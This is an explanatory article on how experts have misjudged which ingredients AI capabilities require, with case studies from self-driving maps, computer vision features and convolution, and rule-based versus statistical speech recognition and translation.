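# When experts misjudge which ingredients an AI capability requires

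## What it means to say a capability needs an ingredient

In artificial intelligence (AI), a prerequisite claim is a claim that no system will have a given capability unless it has a given ingredient. The capability might be playing chess well or translating a novel, and the ingredient might be a component, a method, or a kind of data or knowledge. Experts have made such claims for most of the field's history, and the claims matter because people use them to forecast: if a machine can't do X without Y, and nobody knows how to supply Y, then X is presumably a long way off. That reasoning has sometimes held up, but in other cases somebody has built a system that did X without Y, which is called a bypass.

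The August 2021 Axios article *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps* makes a prerequisite claim in its title. HD (high-definition) maps are road maps, accurate to a few centimetres, that a developer makes before its cars drive the road on their own. 9to5Google reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called such maps a "really bad idea". Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed three Texas cities where its taxis were carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In November 2026, the journalist Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* described Tesla taxis that have no steering wheel.

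Under that title, Axios made a milder claim, that HD maps are "critical to the safe, wide-scale deployment" of self-driving cars. Driverless taxis in a handful of cities refute the title, assuming nothing else in the cars serves the same purpose as an HD map, but they barely change how plausible the milder claim is. Whether this was an expert error therefore depends largely on what "needs" means.

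### A few terms

Most of the systems in these disputes are neural networks, which are programs made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function to the total and sends the result to other units. The adjustable numbers are called weights, and a large network has billions of them.

Training sets a network's weights automatically. In rough outline, the programmers feed in an example, such as a photo of a handwritten digit, and a training program compares the network's answer with the right one. The program then changes every weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. It repeats this process, often many millions of times. The examples are the data. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a system or to run it afterwards.

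Older systems were more often chains of stages that engineers designed one by one. A machine for reading envelopes might have had one stage to find the digits, another to measure their strokes and a third to look up the result in a list. End-to-end learning replaces the chain with one model trained to go from raw input to final output.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems on equal terms. It is only a stand-in for the capability people care about, and a system can score well on the benchmark and still do the job badly. A benchmark score alone therefore doesn't show that a system has bypassed an ingredient the capability was thought to need.

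### Four readings of "needs"

Suppose a post office wants a machine to read handwritten postcodes. Its chief engineer says, "No machine will read these without the list of valid postcodes." Her reason is that handwriting is ambiguous, and a machine that can check the list will reject any reading that isn't a real postcode.

The post office wants the machine to get 95 codes in 100 right. It owns an old machine, a chain of hand-designed stages with the list at the end, and it is trying out a neural network. Here is how the two perform, with numbers made up for the purpose:

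| Postcodes read correctly | With 10,000 example envelopes | With 1,000,000 example envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine, with the list | 95% | 95% |
| Old machine, list removed | 80% | 80% |
| Neural network, no list | 91% | 97% |
| Neural network, with the list | 96% | 98% |

The post office has only the 10,000 envelopes today, so nobody has seen the right-hand column yet. Whether the engineer is right depends on what she means, and she could mean at least four things.

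1. Every possible system needs the list. Nothing that anybody could ever build would manage without it. Call this the in-principle reading.
2. Every system we know how to build needs the list. Some new idea might get round it, but more data and compute for the existing methods would not. This is the known-methods reading.
3. Every system needs the list at today's data and compute. An existing method would manage without it on a bigger budget. This is the present-scale reading.
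4. A system needs the list in order to reach some stated level of performance or safety. Below that level, it can do without. This is the stated-level reading.

With a 95% target, her sentence is true on the present-scale reading, because neither machine reaches 95% with 10,000 envelopes unless it has the list. It is false on the known-methods reading, because the post office already knows how to build the network, which scores 97% without the list when it has a million envelopes. The sentence is therefore also false on the in-principle reading. Had she spoken before anybody thought of using a network, she would have been right about known methods, since the old machine stays at 80% without the list however many envelopes it gets. If the post office raises its target to 98%, her sentence is true in both columns.

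The stated-level reading can be combined with any of the other three. A prerequisite claim means that every system in some set *S* that performs at level *L* contains the ingredient. The in-principle, known-methods and present-scale readings are three choices of *S*, from largest to smallest, and the stated level is a choice of *L*. Anyone who makes a prerequisite claim chooses both, though most people don't state their choices.

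If the claim that a capability needs an ingredient is true of a large set of systems, it is true of every smaller set inside it. The reverse doesn't follow, so evidence about one year's systems can't establish the claim for all possible systems. An expert's evidence is nearly always about a small *S*, and mistakes arise when a reader, or the same expert some years later, treats it as evidence about the largest one. A single system that reaches *L* without the ingredient refutes the claim for any set that includes that system, but no number of systems with the ingredient will prove it.

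The Axios article shows how easily a claim can omit the level of capability it refers to. The title gives no level, unless "nowhere" counts as one, but the sentence in the article specifies safety and a wide scale.

### What can support the claim

The strongest support for saying that a capability needs an ingredient is a proof. Suppose that 2 envelopes in every 100 have a stroke that could equally well be a 1 or a 7, and nothing else on the envelope helps. A reader that doesn't know which postcodes exist can only guess, and half its guesses will be wrong, so it will average 99 in 100 even if it reads the other 98 perfectly. This applies to every possible reader without that knowledge, including ones nobody has thought of. Only an argument of this type can show that an ingredient is needed in principle.

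It is worth being careful about what the argument establishes, however. It establishes that a reader needs to know which postcodes exist if it is to beat 99%. It doesn't establish that the reader needs *the list*. A network that has learned from a million envelopes has come across most of the valid codes along the way, and it can often break the tie from that, even though nobody ever gave it a list. Proofs tend to be like this: completely solid about the thing they define, which may not be quite the thing people were arguing about. (The proofs about perceptrons, a very simple early kind of neural network, hold for the networks their assumptions describe and not for neural networks in general.)

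The next kind of evidence is ablation, which means removing a part and measuring how much worse the system gets. Ablation is better than most of the evidence people offer, but it is evidence about only one system at one scale. When the post office removes the list from the old machine, the score falls from 95% to 80%. That drop has almost no bearing on whether the network needs the list, because the old machine's designers relied on the list to correct errors from the earlier stages. The fairer test is to train the network with and without the list, which gives a gap of five points at 10,000 envelopes and one point at a million.

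The two measurements are far more useful together than either is alone, because a forecaster wants to know whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The table also includes a crossover point, the amount of data or compute beyond which a learned method beats one with built-in knowledge. The network without the list does worse than the old machine at 10,000 envelopes and better at a million, so the crossover point lies somewhere in between. Someone who measures only below that point will have sound evidence for the present-scale reading but may be badly misled about the other readings.

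The failure of all attempts so far is also evidence, but its strength depends on the attempts. If many capable groups have tried hard to do without the ingredient, with plenty of data and compute, and their results have stopped improving, that is decent support for the known-methods reading. If their results are poor but improving every year, that is weak support for any claim beyond the present scale. It is also possible that hardly anybody has tried, because an expert consensus that the ingredient is essential discourages people from building systems without it. The absence of such systems then looks like confirmation of the consensus. So one has to ask how many serious attempts there were before treating the failures as evidence.

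The weakest support for the claim that a capability needs an ingredient is an analogy with how people do the task. An example is the argument that a mail-sorting machine must know the local postcodes because human sorters know them. Human sorters show that the task can be done with that knowledge, not that every design without it fails. They may also rely on the postcodes less than they think, since people are not especially reliable about how they do things. The analogy is still useful if people are the only known example of something that can do the task. Whatever they rely on is then a sensible place to look for the missing piece, and there is some reason to expect that the work it does has to happen somewhere. But the analogy doesn't help show that the machine must have a separate part for that work.

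### Four outcomes

Four words describe well enough what can happen to a prerequisite claim once people have built more systems. We can illustrate each with the post office example by imagining a different future for it each time.

A claim is *dropped* when systems without the ingredient do as well or better and nothing in them performs the ingredient's function. For example, the network reads envelopes as accurately without the postcode list as with it, and it has not learned which postcodes exist.

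A claim is *relocated* when learned weights or training data, rather than a separate part, do the ingredient's work. Here too the network is as accurate without the list of valid postcodes. But when a stroke could be a 1 or a 7, it chooses the digit that makes a real postcode, because it has learned the valid codes from its example envelopes.

A claim is *optional* when systems work without the ingredient but do better, or are safer, with it. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, the network passes the 95% mark without the list and gains a point with it.

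A claim is *confirmed* when no system has reached the stated level without the ingredient. For example, the post office asks for 98%, and every machine that reaches that level uses the list.

Benchmark scores don't show whether an ingredient was dropped or relocated, because in both cases the network matches its rival without any list. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the network or using a test made for the purpose, like the ambiguous stroke. The difference matters for judging how wrong the expert was. An engineer whose claim ends up relocated was right that a good reader has to know which postcodes exist, but wrong about where that knowledge would sit. That is a much smaller mistake than if the knowledge turns out not to matter. For somebody who only wanted to know when the machine would arrive, the two mistakes are equally bad.

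The outcomes can also overlap, and a case need not be assigned to just one. The network in the table has very likely learned the common postcodes from its envelopes but still gets some help from the list on rare ones. The list's work is therefore partly relocated, and the list itself is optional.

Outcomes can change over time. "Confirmed" describes the record up to a given date, at a given level, and unless there is a proof behind it, one new system can change it to any of the other three outcomes. "Optional" can also change, in either direction. The gap between systems with and without the ingredient may close as data and compute grow, or users may start to demand a level of safety that only systems with the ingredient can reach.

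## Hand-built features in computer vision

Object recognition is the task of naming what a photograph shows. A computer receives the photo as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, and two photos of the same dog can have almost no numbers in common if the dog has moved or the light has changed. Around 2010, nearly every competitive system dealt with this by first converting the pixels into hand-built features, which are measurements of an image that people designed. Most vision researchers thought good systems would continue to need them. In 2012, a neural network that used no hand-built features won the field's best-known contest.

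### The pipeline around 2010

In lecture slides, Yann LeCun (2013), a neural-network researcher at New York University, described the standard computer vision design of 2006 to 2012 as a sequence of gradient descriptors, a coding step, pooling and a classifier.

The best-known descriptor was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999. It uses the brightness gradient, meaning how steeply the brightness changes at a pixel and in which direction. In the usual version, the program divides a patch of 16 by 16 pixels into 16 cells and adds up the gradient strength in each of eight directions within each cell. That gives 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, which the program treats as a vector and rescales to a fixed length. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), from 2005, does much the same over a grid covering a whole object, and people often used it to find pedestrians.

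Each step makes the 128 numbers less sensitive to a particular change in the photo. If the whole photo gets brighter by 20 units, the gradients stay the same, because they are differences between neighbouring pixels. If the contrast doubles, all 128 numbers double, and the rescaling reverses this. If an edge shifts by one pixel, it usually stays inside its cell and the sums barely change.

One photo might yield 2,000 descriptors and another 5,000, but the classifier needs a list of fixed length. The simplest solution was the "bag of words", a name borrowed from text processing. A clustering program sorts the descriptors from many photos into, say, 1,000 typical kinds of patch, called visual words, and each new photo becomes a list of 1,000 counts, one for each visual word. The counts don't record where in the photo each patch was, so many systems kept separate counts for different regions.

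Fisher vectors keep more detail than a bag of words. Suppose, for simplicity, that each descriptor is a single number and that one visual word covers values around 10 with a typical spread of 2. Photo A has descriptors with values 11 and 13, and photo B has descriptors with values 7 and 9. The bag of words records a 2 for both photos. A Fisher vector records the descriptors' average distance from the centre, measured in spreads, which is +1 for photo A and −1 for photo B. It also records how scattered they are. Real descriptors contain many numbers, so Fisher vectors are long. With 256 visual words and descriptors compressed to 64 numbers, a Fisher vector has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 entries, compared with 256 for a bag of words.

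The last stage was usually a linear classifier. For each category it multiplies every entry by a weight and adds up the results, and the category with the highest total wins. This was the only stage that learned from labels. (The clustering used training photos too, but not what was in them.)

### Why researchers thought features had to be designed

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the Toronto group that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, recall that most vision researchers thought a vision system needed careful hand design based on a detailed understanding of the task. According to the prologue, these researchers assumed that showing a neural network labelled examples would "never" be enough to classify objects in natural images. "Never" puts no limit on data or compute, so this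 is close to a claim that the approach could not work even in principle. However, this is the winners' summary of their opponents' views, and it names nobody.

However, the prologue also recounts a supporting case, in which the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The prologue doesn't give the paper's title, but it was probably *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which is about labelling every part of a scene. LeCun complained in a public letter to one of the conference's organisers. In *Feature Learning Escapades*, Andrej Karpathy (2014) mentions the letter as a famous example of the trouble that deep learning papers had at vision conferences when he was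 a doctoral student at Stanford.

According to the prologue, the reviewers objected that the system didn't teach anyone how to design another one. That isn't really a prerequisite claim, and a good benchmark score doesn't answer it, since a system can work very well and still have this fault. But rejections like this one discourage the attempts that would test a prerequisite claim.

Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, made a more testable demand. In 2011 Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, was asking colleagues what it would take to convince them about neural networks. Malik told him that he would need results on the real-world datasets vision researchers used, and suggested a contest called PASCAL Visual Object Classes. Hinton thought its dataset was too small, and the conversation turned to ImageNet. This was a pretty good way to be sceptical, because Malik named a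 level of performance and a test that could prove him wrong.

The sceptics also had sound evidence about the systems of the day. Neural networks had been reading handwritten digits for years, but Hinton recalled in an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning* that vision researchers had told him this was "not real vision" and would never work on high-resolution images from the web. LeCun conceded part of the point in his slides for a panel on image recognition, where he wrote that learning the features had so far worked less well for objects than for handwriting. In another set of slides, *Deep Learning* (2008), he described the standard pipeline as the only architecture that can work with 30 training samples per class, about as many as some popular benchmarks supplied.

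The claim was true at the scale of the time, and the leading advocate of the opposite view said so. But the evidence couldn't support any statement about a million images, because hardly anyone had tried working at that scale. Hinton told Mitchell that LeCun realised a neural network could win the ImageNet contest and asked the students and postdocs in LeCun's lab to do it, but they all declined. Hinton says he didn't much want to work on it either, and that his student Ilya Sutskever pushed for it.

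### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photos in roughly 22,000 categories. The annual contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, 50,000 for tuning and 150,000 for testing, each in one of 1,000 categories. The main score was top-5 error, the share of test photos for which the correct label isn't among a system's five best guesses. In 2010 the best entry, which averaged six models built on different features, had an error of 28.2%. By the 2012 contest, a method using Fisher vectors had achieved the best published result on the same photos, 25.7%.

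The ImageNet organizers released the full results of the 2012 challenge on 13 October. The Toronto entry, now known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, had an error of 15.3%, and the best entry using hand-built features had 26.2%. The 15.3% came from combining seven networks, two of which had been trained on extra data.

| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Best feature-based entry: several Fisher-vector classifiers, averaged | 26.2% |
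| One AlexNet network | 18.2% |
| Five AlexNet networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| Those five plus two pretrained on all 15 million photos | 15.3% |

The fairest comparison is probably between 16.4% and 26.2%, since both entries average several models and neither used the extra photos. Even a single network beat the 26.2% entry by eight percentage points.

It is less clear how much this should have surprised a forecaster. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compared the result with the previous two years of the contest and found that it was not more than ten years ahead of the trend. Two years make a short trend, and a result less than ten years ahead of it could still be a large surprise.

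When the group presented its results at a workshop, the audience was impressed but argued about whether the success would carry over to other tasks, such as locating objects in a photo. Within about two years, Ross Girshick and colleagues had adapted AlexNet for object detection and set a new record on PASCAL, the benchmark Malik had first proposed. Hinton told Mitchell that Malik and Andrew Zisserman, two of his most vigorous opponents, looked at the contest results and said he had been right. Zisserman's group was building better networks than Toronto's within about a year.

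### What AlexNet learned in place of the features

AlexNet takes in a photo's pixel values with almost no processing beyond resizing and cropping. It has eight layers of learned weights, the first five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer consists of small filters, each a grid of weights. The network places a filter on one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, moves the filter a few pixels along and repeats. Each filter therefore detects the same pattern everywhere in the image.

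After training, the 96 filters in the first layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network detected edges and stripes at various angles and widths, along with some coloured blobs. They had split the network into two halves, and report that in every run the filters in one half came to respond mostly to particular colours, while those in the other half largely ignored colour. The edge detectors play roughly the same role as SIFT's gradient directions, although nobody had programmed the network to detect gradients.

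The later layers have no such counterpart in the old pipeline. LeCun had written about deeper features like these in his 2008 slides, "We can't build the second layer features by hand!" The last hidden layer represents a photo as 4,096 numbers, and photos with similar numbers tend to show the same kind of thing, such as elephants in different poses, even if their pixels are very different. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the network's top-1 error (how often its first guess is wrong) by about two percentage points.

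Like hand-built features, the network converts pixels into measurements that change little with lighting and position, but it learned how to do so. Some of the designers' knowledge moved into the training data. The Toronto group trained on random crops of each photo and their mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048. This works because moving an object a few pixels doesn't change what it is. They also shifted the colours of the training photos at random, because an object's identity doesn't depend on the lighting. The colour shifts alone cut top-1 error by more than a percentage point. Lowe had built the same facts about images into SIFT.

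AlexNet's design came mostly from the 1980s, and Krizhevsky and colleagues say it took so long to succeed because labelled data and computing power were scarce. Earlier labelled collections had held tens of thousands of photos. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that ImageNet got little attention for a couple of years after its 2009 release, and that many people had doubted Nvidia's 2006 decision to open its graphics processors to other kinds of calculation. Krizhevsky trained the network on two of those processors in five to six days. Two smaller changes also helped. A simpler function inside each unit made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off half the units at random during training, kept the network from memorising its examples.

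There were earlier signs of this in speech recognition. Hinton told Mitchell that in 2009 neural networks were already slightly better than the best existing technology at acoustic modelling, one part of the task, and that the large speech groups had switched to them by 2010. He attributed this to data, since speech researchers already had millions of examples. A forecaster in 2011 would have learned more about the future of computer vision from how neural networks did in fields with plenty of data than from the vision benchmarks.

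Neural-network researchers also misjudged what their approach required. In 2011, as Karpathy remembers it, they were mainly excited about unsupervised learning, in which a network first learns features from unlabelled images. AlexNet did without it, though its creators wrote that they expected it to help. By 2014 Karpathy suspected that learning good features might instead require labelled data. He had been astonished that people could remove the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet, use the rest as a fixed feature extractor and beat the best methods on many other datasets. That also weakened the argument from 30 samples per class, since the million images could come from a different task.

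### Convolution as the next requirement

AlexNet had no hand-built features, but its convolutional layers built in the prior assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. These assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer turns 150,528 input numbers into 290,400 outputs. Connecting every input to every output would take about 44 billion weights, but the layer uses only about 35,000, in 96 shared filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights each.

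Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that the assumptions about images built into convolutional networks were more than a convenience. Recognising objects is so complex, they wrote, that even ImageNet can't fully specify the problem, so a model "should also have lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the missing data. This was a milder version of the view they had just overturned, that recognition required hand-built features. Over the next eight years nearly all the leading image recognisers were convolutional.

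In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues tested a network with little built-in knowledge of how images are laid out. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) makes as few changes as possible to the Transformer, a kind of network that Google researchers had designed for translating text. ViT cuts a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every patch a weighted average of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on how well their contents match. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on the opposite corner from the first layer on. The position codes start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of an image from examples.

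The Google group pretrained the model on one of three collections and then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on ImageNet. The scores are top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test photos for which the model's first guess is right.

| Pretraining data | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million photos | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million photos | 83.97% | 85.15% |
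| JFT-300M, Google's own collection, 303 million photos | 84.15% | 87.12% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the larger ViT model did worse than the smaller one. With 303 million photos, the larger model was three points ahead of the smaller one. The largest, ViT-Huge, reached 88.55% after some extra refinements. The comparable convolutional network, pretrained on the same photos, reached 87.54%, and the previous record, also set by a convolutional network, was 88.4% or 88.5% depending on the version. ViT-Huge beat the record only very narrowly, but it used much less pretraining compute, about 2,500 core-days on Google's chips against 9,900 for the comparable network and 12,300 for the previous record holder.

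The training schedule and other choices also affect how much compute training takes, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran a controlled comparison as well. In that comparison, ViT needed roughly two to four times less compute for the same accuracy. They also trained on random subsets of the big collection to find how much data ViT needs to overtake convolutional networks. One small ViT did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute at 9 million photos, and better at 90 million and above.

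In the trained network, neighbouring patches had similar position codes, as did patches in the same row or column, so the network had learned the two-dimensional layout. Building that layout into the codes by hand didn't improve accuracy (64.0% on a quick test, against 64.2% for the plain codes), while removing position information lowered it by nearly three points. Some parts of the early layers attended only to nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter covers only a small area. This local attention was weaker in hybrid models that had convolutional layers in front, which suggests that it was doing the same job as those layers. Other parts attended to most of the image, which a small filter can't do.

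Learned weights thus took over part of convolution's role. The hybrids show that convolution was also optional. A small hybrid reached 85.58% accuracy, compared with 84.15% for a plain ViT that used slightly less compute. Among large models, however, a hybrid and a plain ViT tied at 87.12%, and the hybrid used slightly more compute.

### Since the Vision Transformer

Vision Transformers' weaker results when trained on ImageNet alone turned out to depend on the training recipe as well as the architecture. Within months, researchers at Facebook had trained them to competitive accuracy on ImageNet's 1.3 million photos by altering the training images much more heavily. The Toronto group had used the same technique, which amounts to supplying the prior through the data.

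In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues, at Facebook and Berkeley, updated a standard convolutional network step by step with newer training methods and design choices from Transformers, but without attention. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, matched or slightly beat Swin, one of the strongest vision Transformers of the time, with a similar amount of computation. Swin had itself reintroduced some of convolution's assumptions by having each patch attend only to a small window around it. The gap between the two families was therefore small, and much of the advantage people had credited to attention came from better training.

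Vision Transformers and convolutional networks were both still in use in 2025. That August, Meta released DINOv3, a set of general-purpose vision models. The largest is a Vision Transformer, which Meta used to train smaller models for cheaper hardware. Some of these are Vision Transformers and others are ConvNeXts, which are convolutional. The largest model learned its features without labels, as Karpathy and others had hoped would be possible in 2011. By 2014, Karpathy had nearly given up on the idea.

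## Grammar and world knowledge in language systems

In translation and speech recognition, experts disagreed about whether systems needed rules of grammar and ordinary facts about the world. The best-known argument came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University. By his own account, he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. By the end of 1958, he wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 people full time. He thought many of them were pursuing an impossible goal, fully automatic high-quality translation, by which he meant output as good as the average qualified translator's with no human editing.

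### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to that survey, Bar-Hillel (1960) asked how a machine would translate "The box was in the pen". In his example, a boy called John has just found the toy box he was looking for. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a playpen, and a translator into most languages has to choose. A human reader picks the playpen at once, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

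Bar-Hillel was arguing against an idea in Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum, which had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver thought that a program could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for readers who already know about the things the words describe. A program that only looked for related words would interpret "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but incorrectly in "The inkstand was in the pen", since the two sentences contain the same words.

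The argument has three premises:

1. Translating as well as a qualified human sometimes takes knowledge of the world that isn't in the text.
2. A machine has that knowledge only if people write it in.
3. People can't write it in, because there is no end to it.

If all three are true, no machine will translate that well unaided. When colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine the knowledge, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which was a fantasy. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right moment. Macklovitch (1995) similarly argued that, to handle the pen example, the machine needs to know the usual sizes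 of things and reason about what can be inside what.

Good translation still requires knowledge of the world, and nobody has managed to write all of that knowledge down. But Bar-Hillel was wrong to assume, with little argument, that people would have to write it into the system. Translation systems now learn it in training from text that people wrote for other reasons.

Bar-Hillel had seen the alternative in *Machine Translation* (1953), where he wrote that full automation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or some combination. That is a pretty good description of what eventually worked. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. His 1960 survey also left room for learning, since he wrote that he didn't believe machines unable to learn would ever consistently translate well.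 But by 1962 he had ruled out learning machines too, at least on the principles then known, and in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) he called speculation about them premature at best. He had good evidence about the methods of his day, but he extended his conclusion to every imaginable program.

Bar-Hillel's argument also has a smaller gap. He did not know how often such sentences occur, and he admitted that a whole article might contain none. He thought that even one would mean the output needed a human editor. But his standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, so a rare kind of error wouldn't by itself keep a machine below that standard.

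### From rules to counts in speech recognition

John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, made a similar argument about speech in a 1969 letter. He wrote that a general phonetic typewriter, a machine that types whatever anyone says, was "simply impossible" unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the speech researcher who did most to prove Pierce wrong, describes the letter's effect as devastating. Most American companies and academics restricted themselves to very limited problems or stayed out of the field. Pierce had also chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. The lack of progress in the years that followed is poor evidence for his view or Bar-Hillel's, because few people were working on these problems.

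Linguists also had an argument against statistics. In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He argued that nobody had ever said either, so any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. This is true of a model that only looks up how often something has occurred, but Liberman notes that it is false of statistical models in general, which can estimate the probability of word sequences they have never encountered. The argument was still very influential. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, quotes Chomsky's 1969 statement that the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless" notion, and adds that most experts in language processing agreed.

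In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began a five-year speech project. The planners wanted a system that could handle connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a narrow task, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the four main systems that Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built.

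| System | How it stored knowledge of language | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I (1972) | Separate modules for sounds, syntax and meaning | 45% of words, 69% of sentences |
| Dragon (1974) | One network of permitted sentences, with probabilities | 51% of sentences |
| Harpy (1976) | One network of permitted sentences, without Dragon's transition probabilities | 3% of words, 5% of meanings |
| Hearsay-II | Separate modules, redesigned | 16% of meanings with Harpy's grammar, 26% with a more complex one |

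The first two rows are averages over several tasks and the others come from a single 1,011-word task, so they aren't strictly comparable. Harpy met the goals, but by having every sentence its grammar allowed built in beforehand. The project wasn't a clear win for statistics either. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, called Dragon clearly the best of the systems, whereas Reddy ranked Harpy and Hearsay-II best.

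Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over IBM's speech group in 1972. After some years with artificial grammars, the group moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, which required a model of English. Stan Petrick, one of the group's linguists, had said he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did, and the group built its model by counting words instead.

The method starts from a formula. Given a sound recording *A*, the recogniser looks for the string of words *W* that makes this product as large as possible:

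P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words, and it takes the place of a grammar. The group estimated the second factor by multiplying together the probability of each word given the two words before it. They got these probabilities by counting three-word sequences (trigrams) in a large body of text.

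Suppose the recogniser has heard "he wants" followed by a sound that could be "to", "two" or "too". A grammarian would write a rule that "wants" can take an infinitive. The statistical program checks its counts. With made-up numbers, "he wants" occurs 1,000 times in the text, followed by "to" 600 times and by "too" never. The raw estimate for "too" is therefore zero, which can't be right, since people do say "he wants too much". Jelinek and his colleagues solved this by mixing in counts of shorter sequences. Let the weights of the mixture be 0.6 for three-word counts, 0.3 for two-word counts and 0.1 for single words. If "too" follows "wants" 2 times in 10,000 and makes up one word in 1,000 overall, its probability is

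0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00016

If "to" follows "wants" half the time, the same calculation for "to" gives about 0.51. All three words sound alike, so the first factor in the formula doesn't distinguish them, and the program picks "to" because it is about 3,000 times more likely than "too". The program contains no rule about infinitives, but its counts reflect the usage that such a rule describes.

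By 1984 Jelinek's group had a system called Tangora that transcribed sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time, provided it had been trained on the speaker's voice and the speaker paused between words. But Jelinek recalls that they were still "sure" a grammatical approach would be better, and in 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to parse a large collection of English sentences by hand. They also tried telling the model the parts of speech of the preceding words, which didn't help. Some more elaborate models did improve on trigrams, but the group decided the gain wasn't worth the complication, and Jelinek thought this was even truer once the internet supplied so much text.

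### Translation without a dictionary or a grammar

In 1987 the IBM group turned to translation and kept the same formula. To translate a French sentence *F*, the program searches for the English sentence *E* that maximises P(*F* | *E*) × P(*E*), as if the speaker had thought in English and a noisy channel had turned it into French. P(*E*) comes from counts of English text, as before. P(*F* | *E*) replaces the bilingual dictionary and translation rules. The group estimated it from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

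Words that translate each other often appear in matching sentences. "House" in those proceedings usually means the House of Commons, and the matching French sentences tend to contain "Chambre" rather than "maison". The program therefore gives "Chambre" a high probability as a translation, though it has been given no information about parliaments.

When Jelinek's group submitted its first results to the 1988 COLING conference, an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the field had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950. Like the vision reviewers who turned down LeCun's group, this reviewer objected to the kind of work, and the quoted passage doesn't mention how good the translations were. Liberman credits the field's later progress to another of the group's habits, testing every program on the same data with the same automatic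 score. DARPA took up this practice from 1986, and small improvements then accumulated for decades.

The early statistical systems would still have failed on Bar-Hillel's sentence, or got it right by luck. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "in the" it cannot use the earlier mention of the toy box. Even in 2009, when statistical methods dominated both fields, Jelinek thought the fields were very far from solving their problems.

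Neural translation, which took over in the mid-2010s, removed that limit. It trains one network end to end on pairs of sentences. The network turns each word into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then mixes in information from the other words, so "pen" gets a different list in a passage about toys than in one about ink. The network writes its translation one word at a time, computing a probability for every word it might write next. This is still a statistical model, but its predictions can depend on the whole passage. When Google replaced its phrase-based statistical system with a neural one in 2016, human raters found about 60% fewer translation errors on a set of simple, isolated sentences.

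Bar-Hillel's warning about fluent errors has held up better than his proof. He advised against programs that always produce smooth text but are right only most of the time, because nothing shows the reader where the errors are. He preferred rough output with the doubtful passages marked. Neural systems make the kind of error he worried about.

Today's language models easily interpret "The box was in the pen." This doesn't quite prove that they have learned the sizes of things, because the earlier word "toy" also suggests a playpen. Testing for that knowledge requires pairs like Bar-Hillel's inkstand sentences, in which the surrounding words stay the same but the meaning changes.

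### The Winograd Schema Challenge

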